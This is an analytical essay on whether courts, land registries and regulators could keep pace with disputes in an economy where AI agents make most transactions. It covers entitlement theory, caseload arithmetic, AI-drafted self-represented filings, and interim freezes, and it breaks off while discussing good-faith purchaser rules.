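# Whether courts and property registries could adjudicate disputes at the speed and volume of an AI-run economy

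## Entitlements, the bodies that decide them, and the argument in outline

Courts, land registries, securities depositories and market regulators settle who owns what and who owes what to whom. People do this work, so it moves at human speed. A clerk examines a deed, and a judge hears two sides and writes down reasons. AI agents, which are AI systems that buy, sell, contract or do other tasks with little human supervision, work much faster, and a firm can run thousands of copies of one. Economists, lawyers and AI researchers have begun to ask what would happen to legal rights if such agents made most transactions, including whether human institutions could keep up with the disputes. If they couldn't, and AI systems made the rulings instead, people might no longer be able to tell whether those rulings respected their rights.

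Suppose Maria owns a building plot in a country whose land register accepts transfers from AI agents and records them within seconds. Her own agent checks her entry once an hour. At 9:04, someone's agent presents a forged authority and sells the plot in Maria's name, and the register accepts the sale. Over the next 56 minutes, agents resell the plot fourteen times, each taking a small profit. When Maria's agent checks at 10:00, it finds a stranger's name on the entry. The last of the fifteen buyers paid full price and had no reason to suspect anything. The forger has disappeared with the first buyer's money. The same could happen with a block of shares, and the pace would seem more plausible.

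Maria has, or had, an entitlement, which is a legally protected claim to something. Here it is a piece of land, but it could also be a share, a debt or the performance of a contract. In *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, the legal scholars Calabresi and Melamed (1972) start from the observation that when two people's interests conflict, the state has to favour one of them, because otherwise the stronger or shrewder one wins. The state must also enforce its decision. In their example, Taney owns a cabbage patch and Marshall, who is bigger, wants a cabbage. Marshall gets it unless the state steps in.

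Protecting Maria's entitlement takes four jobs, and different bodies do them.

The first is recording. A register is an official or authoritative record of who holds an entitlement. A land registry keeps one for land, and a central securities depository and the brokers who hold accounts with it usually keep the records for listed shares. Maria's problem arose in the record, which is also how her agent discovered it.

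Adjudication is a third party's binding decision on a contested claim, made by applying rules to facts. Courts adjudicate, and so do arbitrators when the parties have agreed to use them. Here a court would have to decide whether the authority was forged, a question of fact, and then whether a robbed owner or an innocent buyer has the better claim, a question of law.

Enforcement puts the ruling into effect. Bailiffs or sheriffs can evict an occupier, banks can freeze an account on a court's order, and the registry can change its entry.

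Regulators supervise, mostly dealing with conduct across a whole market rather than one person's claim. A securities regulator licenses brokers, sets conditions for trading and looks for patterns of abuse. A regulator might notice that the same forged credential had turned up in forty other sales that morning, which a court hearing Maria's claim would not see.

Records have to cover people as well as things. *An Economy of AI Agents*, by the economists Hadfield and Koh (2025), traces this need back to antiquity. In Athens a man had to be a citizen to own land or bring a claim in court, and to be a citizen he had to be registered in his father's village unit. Firms today must register with a state before they can sue or be sued in its courts. AI agents have no such system of identity, so Maria may not know whom to sue. Hadfield and Koh discuss two ways to supply one. The law could tie every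 agent to an identified person or company that is liable for whatever it does. But legal systems seldom hold people liable for what they could neither foresee nor control, and users give agents ever broader instructions. Alternatively, the law could treat an agent somewhat like a corporation, able to sue and be sued in its own name, but the agent would then need its own assets for a court to seize.

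### Property rules and liability rules

A court that finds for Maria still has to choose what to give her. Calabresi and Melamed distinguish two main kinds of protection. Under a property rule, anyone who wants the entitlement must buy it from the holder in a voluntary sale, at a price the holder accepts. The law stops or reverses a taking without consent. Under a liability rule, someone may take or destroy the entitlement without the holder's consent by paying a sum that a third party sets, and the holder's protest that she would have asked for more does not count. One house can have both kinds of protection. If Marshall wants Taney's house he must persuade Taney to sell, which is a property rule. If the government wants it for a public purpose it can use its power of compulsory purchase and pay an official valuation, which is a liability rule. (Calabresi and Melamed add a third category,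 entitlements that the holder may not sell at all, which matters less here.)

The weaker protection is useful when owners holding out for more money would block a sale that could benefit everyone. Their main example is a tract of land with 1,000 owners, each of whom values a parcel at $8,000. A neighbouring town of 100,000 people would like a park there, and each of them would pay $100. The land is worth $8 million to its owners and $10 million to the town, so a sale could leave everyone better off. But each owner has a reason to hold out for a larger part of the $2 million difference, and if enough of them do, there is no park. Compulsory purchase at a set price prevents this, but an owner may be paid less than the land is worth to him. Taney, for example, says that his parcel is worth $12,000 to him, though his neighbours sold identical ones for $10,000. He may be bluffing or he may love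 the place. An official valuer cannot tell, so he pays Taney what the land is worth to people in general.

In Maria's case, a property rule would give her the plot back and leave the buyers to recover their money from one another along the chain, as far as they can. Under a liability rule, the last buyer would keep the plot and Maria would receive money from the forger, if he is found, or otherwise perhaps from a compensation fund. This choice matters more the faster assets change hands. A property rule works only if the court can recover the plot and undo what has happened since. A liability rule avoids that, but somebody has to decide how much Maria should receive, which Calabresi and Melamed count as an additional stage of state intervention. So the rule better suited to fast transactions can add work to every dispute. The added work is small for listed shares, because their market price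 is available all day, but a building plot may need a valuer for each side and a hearing.

### An economy run by AI agents

Maria's register belongs to an AI-run economy, meaning one in which AI agents make most transactions, even if people still own every plot and share. Hadfield and Koh describe agents that take an instruction as general as "go make $1 million", then form and carry out their own plans, entering into contracts as they go. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "sandbox economy" for a set of linked digital markets in which agents trade with one another. It classifies such economies by origin (whether someone designed the economy on purpose or it grew up as people adopted agents) and by permeability (how far it and the ordinary human economy can affect each other). The paper forecasts that, without deliberate effort, a vast and highly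 permeable agent economy will emerge by accident. At the limit, it points out, this amounts to AI agents taking part in the existing economy, with its land, shares and courts. A tightly sealed sandbox would worry Maria much less, because her plot would be outside it.

One of their scenarios suggests how many legal claims such an economy could generate. Two people each ask a personal assistant to book a holiday, and both assistants want the same rooms on the same dates. The assistants bargain with a third agent that handles the booking. One assistant accepts a payment from the other to give way, and later spends the money on a concession from someone else in a matter its user cares about more. Two travellers booking for themselves would have made one or two contracts with a hotel. The assistants make several more, each for a small sum, and neither traveller has read any of them. Tomašev and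 colleagues expect pressure towards ever faster bargaining of this sort, which they call high-frequency negotiation by analogy with high-frequency trading in shares.

AI agents that make contracts may also try to enforce them. In *Superintelligence and Law*, the legal scholar Kolt (2026) imagines an agent that buys market data for a start-up, does not receive it, and sues for delivery or a refund. He acknowledges that agents currently lack legal standing to sue, though an agent could ask a human to file on its behalf.

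Very little of this has happened yet. Visa's chief executive, Ryan McInerney, said that consumers use AI to shop but are not yet letting agents control the payment, as PYMNTS's *Visa CEO Says AI Shopping Has Arrived but Agentic Payments Haven't* (2026) reported in September. Most of the available figures for payments by agents concern x402, a protocol that the cryptocurrency company Coinbase introduced in May 2025. When an agent requests something from an online service, the service replies with a price and a payment address. The agent's wallet then signs a transfer in a stablecoin (a digital token that tracks the dollar), and the service grants access, without a person having to approve anything. *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) cites a count by the blockchain analysis firm Chainalysis of more than 138 million agent payments on Base, Coinbase's blockchain. A Chinese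 summary of the same research, FintecDaily's *1.38 亿笔链上支付之后，AI Agent 到底在买什么？* (2026), puts the total across all blockchains at more than 165 million payments, worth more than $50 million. The average payment was roughly 30 cents, and 87% of payments were for ten cents or less.

Even these counts may overstate how much agents buy. Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, argue that an interested party can manufacture x402 payments almost for free, because an intermediary covers the transaction fee and nothing on the blockchain identifies who controls a payment. PYMNTS's *AI Micropayments Point to Crypto’s Role in Agentic Commerce* (2026) likewise warned that genuinely autonomous commerce is harder to measure than the headline totals suggest. Agents also mostly buy things that registers don't record. The largest category is answers from AI models, which cost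 a few cents each, followed by data and search. An answer at that price is not worth suing over, and the buyer has used it before a dispute could start. An AI-run economy in land, shares and large contracts is therefore a forecast, and so is any argument about its effect on the courts.

### The argument

The worry comes down to four premises and a conclusion.

1. Disputes will outnumber the decisions that human institutions can make.
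2. Assets will move faster than a human decision can catch them.
3. Procedures that economise on human decisions will not close the gap, so AI systems must adjudicate.
4. People cannot check AI rulings well enough to know that those rulings respect their rights.

Conclusion: people lose either timely adjudication or verification.

Premise 1 is about the volume of disputes. If agents make many times more contracts than people do, and disputes grow anywhere near in proportion, courts will receive cases faster than they can close them and the backlog will keep growing. Premise 2 is about speed. Maria's dispute would be just as hard if it were the only case in the country that morning. Volume and speed call for different remedies. Twice as many judges would shorten the queue, but Maria's plot went through fifteen buyers before any judge could have read the first page of her claim. A rule that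 froze every plot for a day after a sale would have protected her, though it would not have shortened the queue. Tomašev and colleagues are concerned with speed when they write that agents can take thousands of decisions in an instant, so safeguards have to be in place beforehand.

Legal systems already have ways to settle many claims with few decisions, such as deciding one case for a whole group or sending only difficult cases to a judge. According to premise 3, these will not be enough, so AI adjudicators, meaning AI systems that draft or issue binding decisions, must do the rest. Hadfield and Koh hold that markets of AI agents will need digital institutions to adjudicate their transactions, but leave open what those institutions would look like. Tomašev and colleagues call automated oversight agents critical at the volumes they expect, but add that such agents cannot do the job alone.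 Kolt notes that some American federal judges already use AI in researching and drafting their opinions.

Premise 4 depends on verification, which means that a person has good grounds for believing an entitlement was respected, and that those grounds do not rest wholly on the decider's word. Kolt describes several ways AI-made law could prevent this. Rules might change too quickly for anyone to know what they are on a given day, or an AI system might reason in terms that no human reader can follow. A second opinion might not help much either, because developers are likely to build legal AI systems on a few underlying models, so two systems with different names could make the same mistake (a correlated error). If Maria lost before one AI adjudicator and appealed to another built on the same model, their agreement would give her less reason to trust the result than the agreement of two judges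 who had considered her case separately.

Either of the first two premises would be enough to create a gap between what people need decided and what human institutions can decide in time, so anyone who denies the gap has to answer both. The argument also needs premise 3, because human institutions could cope if simpler procedures closed the gap, and premise 4, because people who could check AI rulings could hand over the work and still know what they were entitled to. The conclusion would follow even if AI adjudicators were more accurate than any court, because Maria, told in under a second that the plot belongs to the last buyer, would have only the adjudicator's word for it.

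## Whether disputes would outnumber the decisions courts can make

Premise 1 depends on how many transactions take place, what share of them lead to a dispute, and what share of disputes need a human decision (the escalation rate).

*human cases per year = transactions per year × dispute rate × escalation rate*

Suppose people and agents together make a trillion transactions a year, or about 125 for every person alive. If one in 10,000 leads to a dispute, there are 100 million disputes. If 1% of those need a human decision, judges receive a million cases. At 500 cases per judge per year, 2,000 judges can decide them.

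If transactions grew a thousandfold while the two rates stayed the same, each person would account for about 340 transactions a day. That is plausible because agents pay separately for each search and each answer from an AI model. Judges would receive a billion cases a year, and the world would need two million judges to decide them. For the original 2,000 judges to be enough, the combined rate would have to fall from one case needing a human judge per million transactions to one per billion. That could happen if, say, one transaction in 300,000 led to a dispute and one dispute in 3,000 needed a judge.

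Nobody has measured either rate for AI agents, so these figures only illustrate the arithmetic. At these rates, the roughly 165 million agent payments counted so far would produce 165 cases, about a third of one judge's annual workload. Premise 1 is a forecast that transactions will grow faster than the two rates fall.

### Why queues fail abruptly

As a court's caseload nears its capacity, delays grow faster than the caseload. For example, a judge who can decide 500 cases a year needs about three-quarters of a day for an average case. In the simplest textbook queue, cases arrive at random and vary in length, and the judge hears them in order. The mean delay from filing to decision, in years, is then 1/(capacity − arrivals), with both measured in cases per year.

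| Cases arriving per year | Mean delay |
|---|---|
| 450 | 7 days |
| 475 | 15 days |
| 490 | 37 days |
| 495 | 73 days |
| 499 | 1 year |
| 500 or more | grows without limit |

If a judge can decide 500 cases a year, an increase from 450 to 495 new cases a year adds 10% to the work but makes the delay ten times as long. When several cases arrive in the same week, the judge needs spare time later to clear them, because earlier idle time can't be saved. The judge has room for 50 extra cases a year at 450 arrivals, but only five at 495. Past 500, the backlog never clears. With 600 arrivals it grows by 100 cases a year, so after five years a new claimant has a full year's work ahead of her in the queue.

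Real courts differ from this model in several ways. A court with a hundred judges can share one queue among them, which evens out bunched arrivals and keeps delays short until the court is even closer to its limit. Sharing a queue doesn't raise that limit, so a large court can have short delays until shortly before it is overwhelmed. Judges can also spend less time on each case, and long delays deter some people from suing. Both keep the queue finite, but the formula doesn't account for the harm done by rushed decisions and claims that are never brought.

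### What courts face now

American federal courts received about 246,600 civil cases in fiscal year 2025, excluding prisoners' petitions, in the 89 of 94 districts covered by *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (Zhang, Esposito and Yang, 2026). The million cases in the first example would be about four times that number. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) puts civil filings in 2025 at 14.4% above their average before generative AI. With that increase, a judge who has capacity for 500 cases a year and used to receive 450 would now receive 515. Congress sets the number of permanent federal judgeships and has added few since 1990.

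State courts handle more than 90% of American civil litigation, and some of them saw a surge in cases well before AI chatbots became common. Consumer debt collection lawsuits rose from 1.7 million in 1993 to about 4 million in 2013, according to *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper* (Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026). By 2019, these lawsuits made up 37% of civil cases in Michigan's district courts.

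*Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) reports that some German social courts, which hear disputes over welfare benefits, had 55% more cases in 2025 than the year before. The courts attributed most of the increase to AI-generated claims, and some of the letters ran to more than 4,000 pages. A 55% increase would overload any court already working at two-thirds of its capacity.

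Briggs (2026), a justice of the UK Supreme Court, predicts in the speech *AI and Civil Justice* that England and Wales will face a "tsunami" of small and medium-sized civil claims. Ten years ago the civil courts ran a surplus of about £100 million a year, which might have paid for more judges, but the pandemic eliminated it. Briggs doubts that taxpayers will fund a big increase in judges now, because the criminal courts have an ever-growing backlog and a stronger call on the money.

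### What cheaper legal work does to the two rates

The economist Thompson (2024), in *AI and the law*, identifies two opposing effects of AI on the number of disputes. In his example, the buyer and seller of a used van can pay a lawyer to write a contract that settles who pays if the battery dies or the tyres wear out, or they can leave those questions open and go to court if something breaks. AI makes contracts cheaper to write, so more contracts cover such problems and fewer breakdowns turn into disputes. Thompson calls this the contracting effect. But AI also makes going to court cheaper, and this produces a litigation effect, which weakens the reason for writing a thorough contract.

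Which effect is stronger depends on the market. Thompson expects less litigation over commercial property and large infrastructure projects, where even minor problems are expensive and it is worth continuing to fill gaps in contracts. He expects more in commodity trading and mass consumer goods. Accidents, defamation and other wrongs between strangers involve no contract, so only the litigation effect applies and lawsuits should increase. Agents today mostly buy standard services at a few cents each, which resemble commodities more than commercial property. But Thompson notes that people who trade repeatedly have informal ways to resolve problems, and agents may buy from the same supplier thousands of times.

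More thorough contracts may not reduce disputes as much as the contracting effect suggests. Merger agreements grew from 35 pages to 88 between 1996 and 2016, and Curl and colleagues attribute part of such growth to lawyers on each side trying to outmanoeuvre the other. In *The Decline (and Fall) of Contracts' Empire?*, the law professor Hoffman expects firms to redraft their consumer contracts once customers can use AI to argue with them. Firms would make the grounds for refusing a claim vaguer, so that they are harder to challenge, and would make deadlines and paperwork requirements stricter. He doubts that the overall number of lawsuits will change much.

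The escalation rate depends heavily on settlement. In *Hyperlaw*, Thompson (2026) argues that AI will make disputes less likely to settle, and some invented figures show how. Say the van breaks down and $5,000 is at stake. Quincy thinks he has a 60% chance of winning, and a trial would cost him $1,000, so he will accept anything above $2,000. Genevieve thinks she has a 40% chance of losing, and a trial would cost her $1,000 too, so she will pay up to $3,000. They can settle for any sum in between. If AI cuts each side's trial costs to $400, Quincy will want at least $2,600 and Genevieve will pay at most $2,400, so they will go to trial.

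The example depends on the two disagreeing about the odds. Thompson holds that disagreement fixed, but AI might shrink it. If both sides consult good models and each gets an estimate of even odds, Quincy will accept as little as $2,100 and Genevieve will pay up to $2,900, so they can settle again despite the lower costs. Agents built on the same few models might agree about the odds more often than people do, even if the models are wrong. I see no way to tell in advance which of these forces is stronger, and Thompson also calls the net effect on the number of disputes hard to predict.

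Arbel (2025), in *Judicial Economy in the Age of AI*, is more confident that litigation will boom. He starts with the disputes that never reach a court, citing studies that put unresolved legal problems in the United States at around 120 million a year. Most are dropped early, because someone has to notice an injury, work out who is responsible and see it as a legal claim. Many people who are underpaid, for example, say they were "stiffed" and take no further action. A chatbot can take a tenant with a mouldy bathroom through all three steps in a few minutes for almost nothing, while lawyers charge an average of $292 an hour.

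Arbel also provides something close to a real escalation rate. Workers in the United States generally have to take discrimination complaints to a federal agency, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, before they can sue. He calculates that about 3.6% of the complaints left unresolved there become lawsuits. That is in the same range as the 1% in the first example, though he counts lawsuits filed, many of which end without a judge deciding who was right. If 1% of the 120 million unresolved problems went to court, there would be 1.2 million more cases a year. Curl and colleagues cite Arbel for a very rough estimate that litigation will grow two- to fivefold. That would overwhelm many courts, but it is a tiny fraction of a thousandfold rise.

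### People who sue without a lawyer

The best evidence so far comes from American federal courts, where people may bring cases without a lawyer. Shah and Levy assembled records of more than 4.5 million civil cases from fiscal years 2005 to 2026, excluding prisoners' cases and organised mass litigation. They matched these to 46 million docket entries, which record the events in each case. For nearly two decades, about 11% of cases involved someone without a lawyer. The share was still 11.4% in 2023, then rose to 14.5% in 2024 and 16.8% in 2025. The number of such cases rose from an average of 23,210 a year to 41,490, which accounts for 59% of the growth in all civil filings.

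Self-represented plaintiffs account for nearly all of the increase. They brought an average of 19,705 cases a year before 2023 and 39,167 in 2025, while cases with only a self-represented defendant fell slightly. The growth came in cases that mainly require a clear written account of what happened, such as civil rights and consumer credit cases. Patent and securities cases, which need long expert work, hardly changed. Employment suits by people without lawyers rose 49% in 2025, according to a law firm's count reported in *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* (Strom, 2026).

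Each case also involves more work. In the second quarter of 2025, self-represented cases produced 158% more docket entries per court in their first 180 days than before generative AI. This was partly because there were more cases and partly because entries per case rose from 16.9 to 23.3. Entries also rose in cases with lawyers, from 18.2 to 22.5 per case. Shah and Levy still found that cases take no longer to finish. That is mildly reassuring, but a large court could be near its limit before cases start taking longer, and much of a lawsuit's length is time that the rules give the parties to respond.

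A surge in cases can be concentrated in one small court. Self-represented cases in the federal district of Vermont rose more than twentyfold in two years, from 51 in 2022 to 1,121 in 2024, while the national total barely changed as a result. Nearly all the new cases came from immigrants asking a judge to order the immigration service to decide their overdue applications. Applicants had shared instructions online, including a widely read guide that told people to have Microsoft's Copilot write the petition and pay a freelance lawyer $150 to check it.

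To see whether AI was writing the filings, Shah and Levy ran a commercial detector, Pangram, on 200 randomly chosen complaints from each year from 2019 to 2026, some filed by lawyers and some by people representing themselves. The detector found AI text in one of the 800 complaints filed before 2023. After that the share rose every year, to 10.5% in 2025 and 18% in early 2026.

None of this proves that AI caused the increase. Everyone gained access to chatbots at about the same time, so there is no group without access to compare with, and Shah and Levy say they have not identified a causal effect. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* offers other explanations. Household debt reached $18.8 trillion by the end of 2025. The biggest jump in filings came that year, when the federal government was dropping consumer-protection cases and had frozen new civil rights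 litigation, which left people to sue for themselves.

The debt explanation fits the data poorly. Lenders sue people who fall behind, so debt hardship should produce more defendants without lawyers, but their number fell. The reply also cites a rise in self-representation from 10% to 14% of the docket between 2008 and 2012, but in the court statistics that Zhang and colleagues use, the share stayed between 9.5% and 12.1% every year from 2005 to 2022, including during the recession. The retreat of federal enforcement is harder to dismiss because it would produce new plaintiffs in civil rights cases in 2025.

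Zhang and colleagues get somewhat closer to a causal estimate by using prisoners as a comparison group. Prisoners also file many cases without lawyers in the same courts, but presumably have much less access to chatbots. A change in a court's fees or in how it records cases should affect both groups similarly. Relative to prisoners' petitions, the self-represented share of other cases rose by 0.3 percentage points in 2023, 1.5 in 2024 and 6.6 in 2025, or 5.7 in 2025 after an adjustment for an earlier trend. A policy change that affected only people outside prison, such as weaker civil rights enforcement, could still explain some of this. However, they also found no increase in California's small-claims courts, where a claimant fills in a one-page form and lawyers may not appear. This fits the AI explanation better, because if hardship or politics were driving people to court, one would expect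 some increase there too.

The Georgetown reply also objects that the benchmark Shah and Levy cite for Pangram did not include legal text, that such detectors wrongly flag people writing in a second language, and that they miss AI text once someone has paraphrased it. The detector flagged only one of 800 complaints from before ChatGPT was in wide use, which largely answers the first objection because those complaints are legal text. This result answers the second less well, since the archive the sample came from contains relatively few complaints by people without lawyers. If the third is right, the true share is higher than 18%.

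Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, found a similar rise in the share of self-represented plaintiffs, from 11.33% to 16.94%, across about 2.8 million filings. Cohen-Sasson also scored the text of 12,842 complaints for signs of AI drafting. Among recent complaints not written on a court's standard form, courts dismissed 61.1% of those that looked AI-written and 53.6% of the rest. The AI-like complaints cited more law and came more often from first-time filers, but they won no more often. Shah and Levy, by contrast, saw little change in how self-represented cases end. The two results are compatible because the AI-like group is only about 14% of these complaints, so a 7.5-point gap would move the overall dismissal rate by only about one point.

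In its reply, Georgetown Law objects to the word "burden", which Shah and Levy use for the effect on courts. It argues that the word blames people for using the only help they can afford, and lets off companies that file debt suits in bulk. It also notes that by Shah and Levy's own figures, self-represented people now lose less often (13% of resolved cases, down from 19%) and settle slightly more. This complaint about tone is fair, and it matters for what courts should do, because turning away good claims denies people what the law owes them. It matters less for premise 1, because a strong claim takes up a judge's time just as a weak one does, and often takes more.

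### How courts keep the numbers down

Courts seldom let a queue grow forever. Arbel compares them to thermostats because when cases pile up, judges and legislators make it harder to file new ones. They raise fees, demand more detail in the first filing, or require people to go through an agency first. Thompson likewise expects courts to respond to a surge with higher fees or narrower rules about who may sue, and thinks this might cancel much of the effect of cheap litigation.

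Schmitz and colleagues studied how governments respond to such surges across public services. They collected 84 cases from 11 jurisdictions in which officials or reputable outside sources attributed a surge in demand to AI. Nineteen involved courts and legal services. In 14 of the 84, the government added friction, such as a fee or a limit on access. Based on earlier surges, they think such measures will probably contain most new ones. But friction deters poor and vulnerable people most, and AI weakens some forms of it. Rules requiring a detailed, well-argued complaint used to filter out people who were unsure of their case, because writing one took so much effort, but Arbel points out that with AI it no longer does.

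Courts also have less freedom than other offices to ration access. A patent office might cap applications per person, but *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that a cap on lawsuits would be far harder to justify, because going to court is a right. Courts do limit the length of appeal briefs, and a person with a record of abusive lawsuits may need a judge's permission to sue again without a lawyer.

The obvious alternative is to add judges. Arbel calculates that if the United States gave its federal courts all the money it spends on civil legal aid, about $2.7 billion, their budget would grow by roughly 30%. Curl and colleagues are more hopeful about finding the money, for instance by taxing firms that finance other people's lawsuits, but they think the pace of human decision-makers limits how much AI can speed up the law. An AI system can draft a claim in seconds, but a judge still has to read it.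 If claims multiply, judges will take longer or hand more work to assistants. Curl and colleagues acknowledge that their case for keeping people involved is a value judgement. Someone who did not share it could remove the limit by letting AI systems decide cases, though how well those systems would decide is a separate question.

Debt collection shows what can happen when cases rise sharply and courts don't add judges. More than 70% of defendants lose by default because they never respond, even though many of the claims have no merit. Some courts pass cases to assistants or run what Curl and colleagues call "judgeless courtrooms", with loose standards of evidence. These courts nominally handled millions of cases, but in terms of the formula, they did so by cutting the escalation rate without finding out which disputes needed a judge. A modest backlog is therefore weak evidence against premise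 1, because the queue can stay short even when disputes outnumber the decisions courts can make, if enough people give up or lose by default.

### Disputes that agents make

All of this evidence concerns people who used AI to write up their own grievances about a job, a landlord or a visa. In almost all of the 84 surges that Schmitz and colleagues found, AI wrote the text and a person did everything else. They saw no clear sign yet of agents handling the whole process. Disputes between agents would differ in several ways, some making it more likely that disputes would outnumber court decisions and others making it less likely.

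Most such disputes would involve very small sums. Filing a case in an American federal court costs $405, as much as about 1,350 average agent payments. A complete electronic record of what the agents ordered and received could settle many questions of fact that now take up court time. Since agents cannot yet sue in their own names, a person also has to decide that a claim is worth pursuing. For small purchases, these factors could bring the escalation rate very close to zero.

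The dispute rate could also rise. People overlook most small wrongs or let them go, which is why so many of Arbel's 120 million problems stay out of court. An agent can compare every delivery with every order and complain about each shortfall, without embarrassment or fatigue. If one transaction in 1,000 goes slightly wrong and agents contest every one, a thousand trillion transactions a year would produce a trillion disputes. The 2,000 human judges could keep up only if no more than one in a million of those disputes reached them.

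Agents may also fail at the same time. The queue formula assumes that cases arrive independently, but a faulty update to a widely used model could spoil a million orders in an hour. If 1% of those led to a claim that needed a judge, courts would receive 10,000 cases within hours, enough to occupy one judge for twenty years. Many of the cases would raise the same question, though, so one ruling might settle most of them if the law allowed it.

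The fee does not deter claims over land, shares and large contracts, and one wrong can lead to many cases. If Maria gets her plot back, each of the fifteen buyers has to recover his money from whoever sold to him, so a single forged document can produce up to fifteen claims besides hers. If the register had held the first sale for a day, there would have been only one claim.

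## What happens to an asset while a claim to it is pending

Even a court with no other cases would be too slow for Maria. Somebody has to notice a wrong and gather evidence, the other side needs time to prepare an answer, and a judge has to hear them both. If that takes a year, an asset that changes hands once a second will have had about 31 million owners by the time of judgment. Extra judges can shorten the wait for a hearing, but not the time both sides need to prepare. Premise 2, that assets will move faster than a human decision can catch them, could therefore hold even where courts have no backlog.

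Thieves can already move some assets within minutes. On 29 October 2026 hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. Most of it left in about 20 minutes, according to The Straits Times' *Gone in 20 minutes, how the biggest heist in crypto history unfolded* (2026). Thousands of transactions followed, many of them sending funds back to addresses the thieves had already used. Chainalysis took this as a sign that the thieves were using automation to hide the trail. American authorities blame North Korea, which denies involvement.

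A court can freeze an asset until trial, undo any sales afterwards, or leave the asset with its latest holder and award money to the person who lost it. Lawmakers can also slow transfers down before anyone files a claim.

### Freezing the asset

A judge can stop the sale of a plot without deciding who owns it. In England and Wales the usual tool is an interim injunction, a temporary order that normally lasts until trial. Judges once asked claimants to show a convincing case at this stage, so the hearing often became a rehearsal of the trial. As Oxford University Press' *Interim injunctions question* explains, the House of Lords ended that practice in a case called *American Cyanamid*, because the order exists only to preserve a party's position. 8 New Square's *Interim Injunctions Finding The Balance* lists the four questions that judges have asked since:

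1. Is there a serious question to be tried?
2. If the judge refuses the order and the claimant later wins, would money make up for her loss?
3. If the judge grants the order and the defendant later wins, would money make up for his?
4. Which course would do less harm overall (the "balance of convenience")?

If the fourth question has no clear answer, the judge leaves things as they are. Maria would probably get her order, because a forged authority raises a serious question, money may not replace a particular plot, and a trader who cannot resell for a few months loses only money.

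A freezing order stops a defendant from hiding or spending assets he might need to pay a judgment (Dougherty, Clerk and Mackenzie, *Freezing Orders*, 2025). These need not be the assets in dispute. Maria, for example, would want an order against the forger's bank account. Littleton Chambers' *Freezing injunctions are permitted without an underlying cause of action* summarises the test. The applicant needs a good arguable case, the respondent must have assets that a judgment could reach, and there must be a real risk that he will deal with them outside the ordinary course of business.

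Courts can make these orders quickly. Under the Civil Procedure Rule Committee's *Civil Procedure (Amendment) Rules 2025*, an applicant for an injunction normally gives the other side at least three days' notice. If she has a good reason for secrecy, she can apply without telling the other side, filing her papers two hours before the hearing if possible. Stevens & Bolton's *The freezing injunction at 50* notes that claimants typically seek freezing orders this way, because a warning could prompt the defendant to move his assets. In an emergency, an applicant can apply remotely or outside court hours. *Litigation 2025*, a Chambers guide for lawyers, says High Court judges take urgent applications at night and at weekends and sometimes decide them within hours.

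Because the judge has heard only one side, the rules require a later hearing that the other side can attend. The applicant must normally also give an undertaking in damages, which is a promise to compensate the defendant for any harm the order causes, if the court later decides the applicant should.

Maria's plot changed hands every four minutes. At that pace, agents would resell it about 108,000 times in the 300 days that a trial might take, but only 30 times in the two hours before an urgent order. The urgent order would therefore prevent nearly all of the resales, but it might name the wrong person, because whoever held the plot when Maria's lawyer applied for the order would have sold it before the judge read the application. An order that binds the operator of the register works better, since every later transfer has to go through the register.

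The stablecoin issuers Tether and Circle can block any wallet that holds their coins. In the Binance theft, Tether froze $971 million 37 minutes after the main theft and Circle froze $823 million three minutes later, according to figures from the analysis firm TRM Labs in Novaknown's *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (2026). Reuters' *North Korean launderers turn to little-known crypto services to move Binance haul* (2026) reported that issuers had frozen about $2.85 billion by late November. But the thieves had also stolen, or converted other assets into, about $2.4 billion in bitcoin and ether, which have no issuer. Nobody can freeze those unless the thieves send them to an exchange that is willing to help, or the police obtain the thieves' private keys.

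The dollar tokens could move as fast as the bitcoin, so speed alone does not explain why a much larger share of the tokens was caught. Premise 2 is much stronger for assets whose record nobody controls, but today someone does control the records for land and listed shares. Still, a company that freezes an account in 40 minutes has hardly had time to hear from the account holder, so fast freezes need an easy way to correct mistakes.

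### What a freeze costs

A freeze protects the claimant at the holder's expense. Suppose a court freezes $1 million for 300 days and the holder could have earned 10% a year on it. Ignoring compound interest, the freeze costs him

*$1,000,000 × 10% × 300/365 ≈ $82,000.*

If AI-driven growth raised the return on an ordinary investment to 100% a year, the same freeze would cost about $822,000. The court would have to resolve the claim in 30 days to keep the cost at $82,000. Faster growth makes delay more expensive even if assets change hands no more often than they do now.

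This also makes it harder for a claimant to get a freeze. Her undertaking in damages would have to cover $822,000, and 33 Bedford Row's *Commercial Injunction* quotes a passage from *American Cyanamid* in which Lord Diplock treated a claimant's ability to pay as relevant. Someone with a strong claim but modest savings might therefore not get the order. There is also a risk that a wealthy claimant might misuse one. 8 New Square describes disputes in which a firm with a monopoly earns so much by keeping a rival out that it profits even if it later has to compensate the rival.

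The $822,000 figure is right only if the asset earns nothing during the freeze, which is true of idle cash but not of most property. A landlord can keep collecting rent on a building that he cannot sell, and frozen shares still pay dividends. The holder loses the chance to sell the asset or borrow against it, which may be worth much less than $822,000. English judges can also order an urgent sale, so that a buyer can use the asset while the two sides argue over the proceeds. If someone claims goods that another person holds, the court can let the claimant take them before trial in return for a payment into court. The cost of the delay then depends on what the money earns while the court holds it. Replacing the asset with money works well for a shipment of copper but badly for a house, because the person who wins the case may want the house rather than the money.

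### Undoing the sales

If no freeze arrives in time, the court has to decide who keeps the asset. The traditional starting rule is that nobody can pass on a better title than they have. The forger had no title to Maria's plot, so neither the first buyer nor the fourteen after him got one. Under that rule alone, a court could return an asset to its owner after 31 million sales as easily as after one, provided it could find the asset. The buyers would have to settle their claims among themselves.

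Such a rule is hard on buyers, who would have to investigate every earlier sale, so most legal systems protect some people who buy in good faith. New York's commercial code has a recent version of this protection for "controllable electronic records", a category that can include cryptocurrency and other digital tokens. Under the text on the New York State Senate's website, a buyer ordinarily acquires whatever rights the seller had, but a "qualifying purchaser" takes the record free of anyone else's property claim. According to a presentation from the Maine Legislature, to qualify, a buyer must obtain control of the record, give value for it, act in good faith and have no notice of a competing claim.

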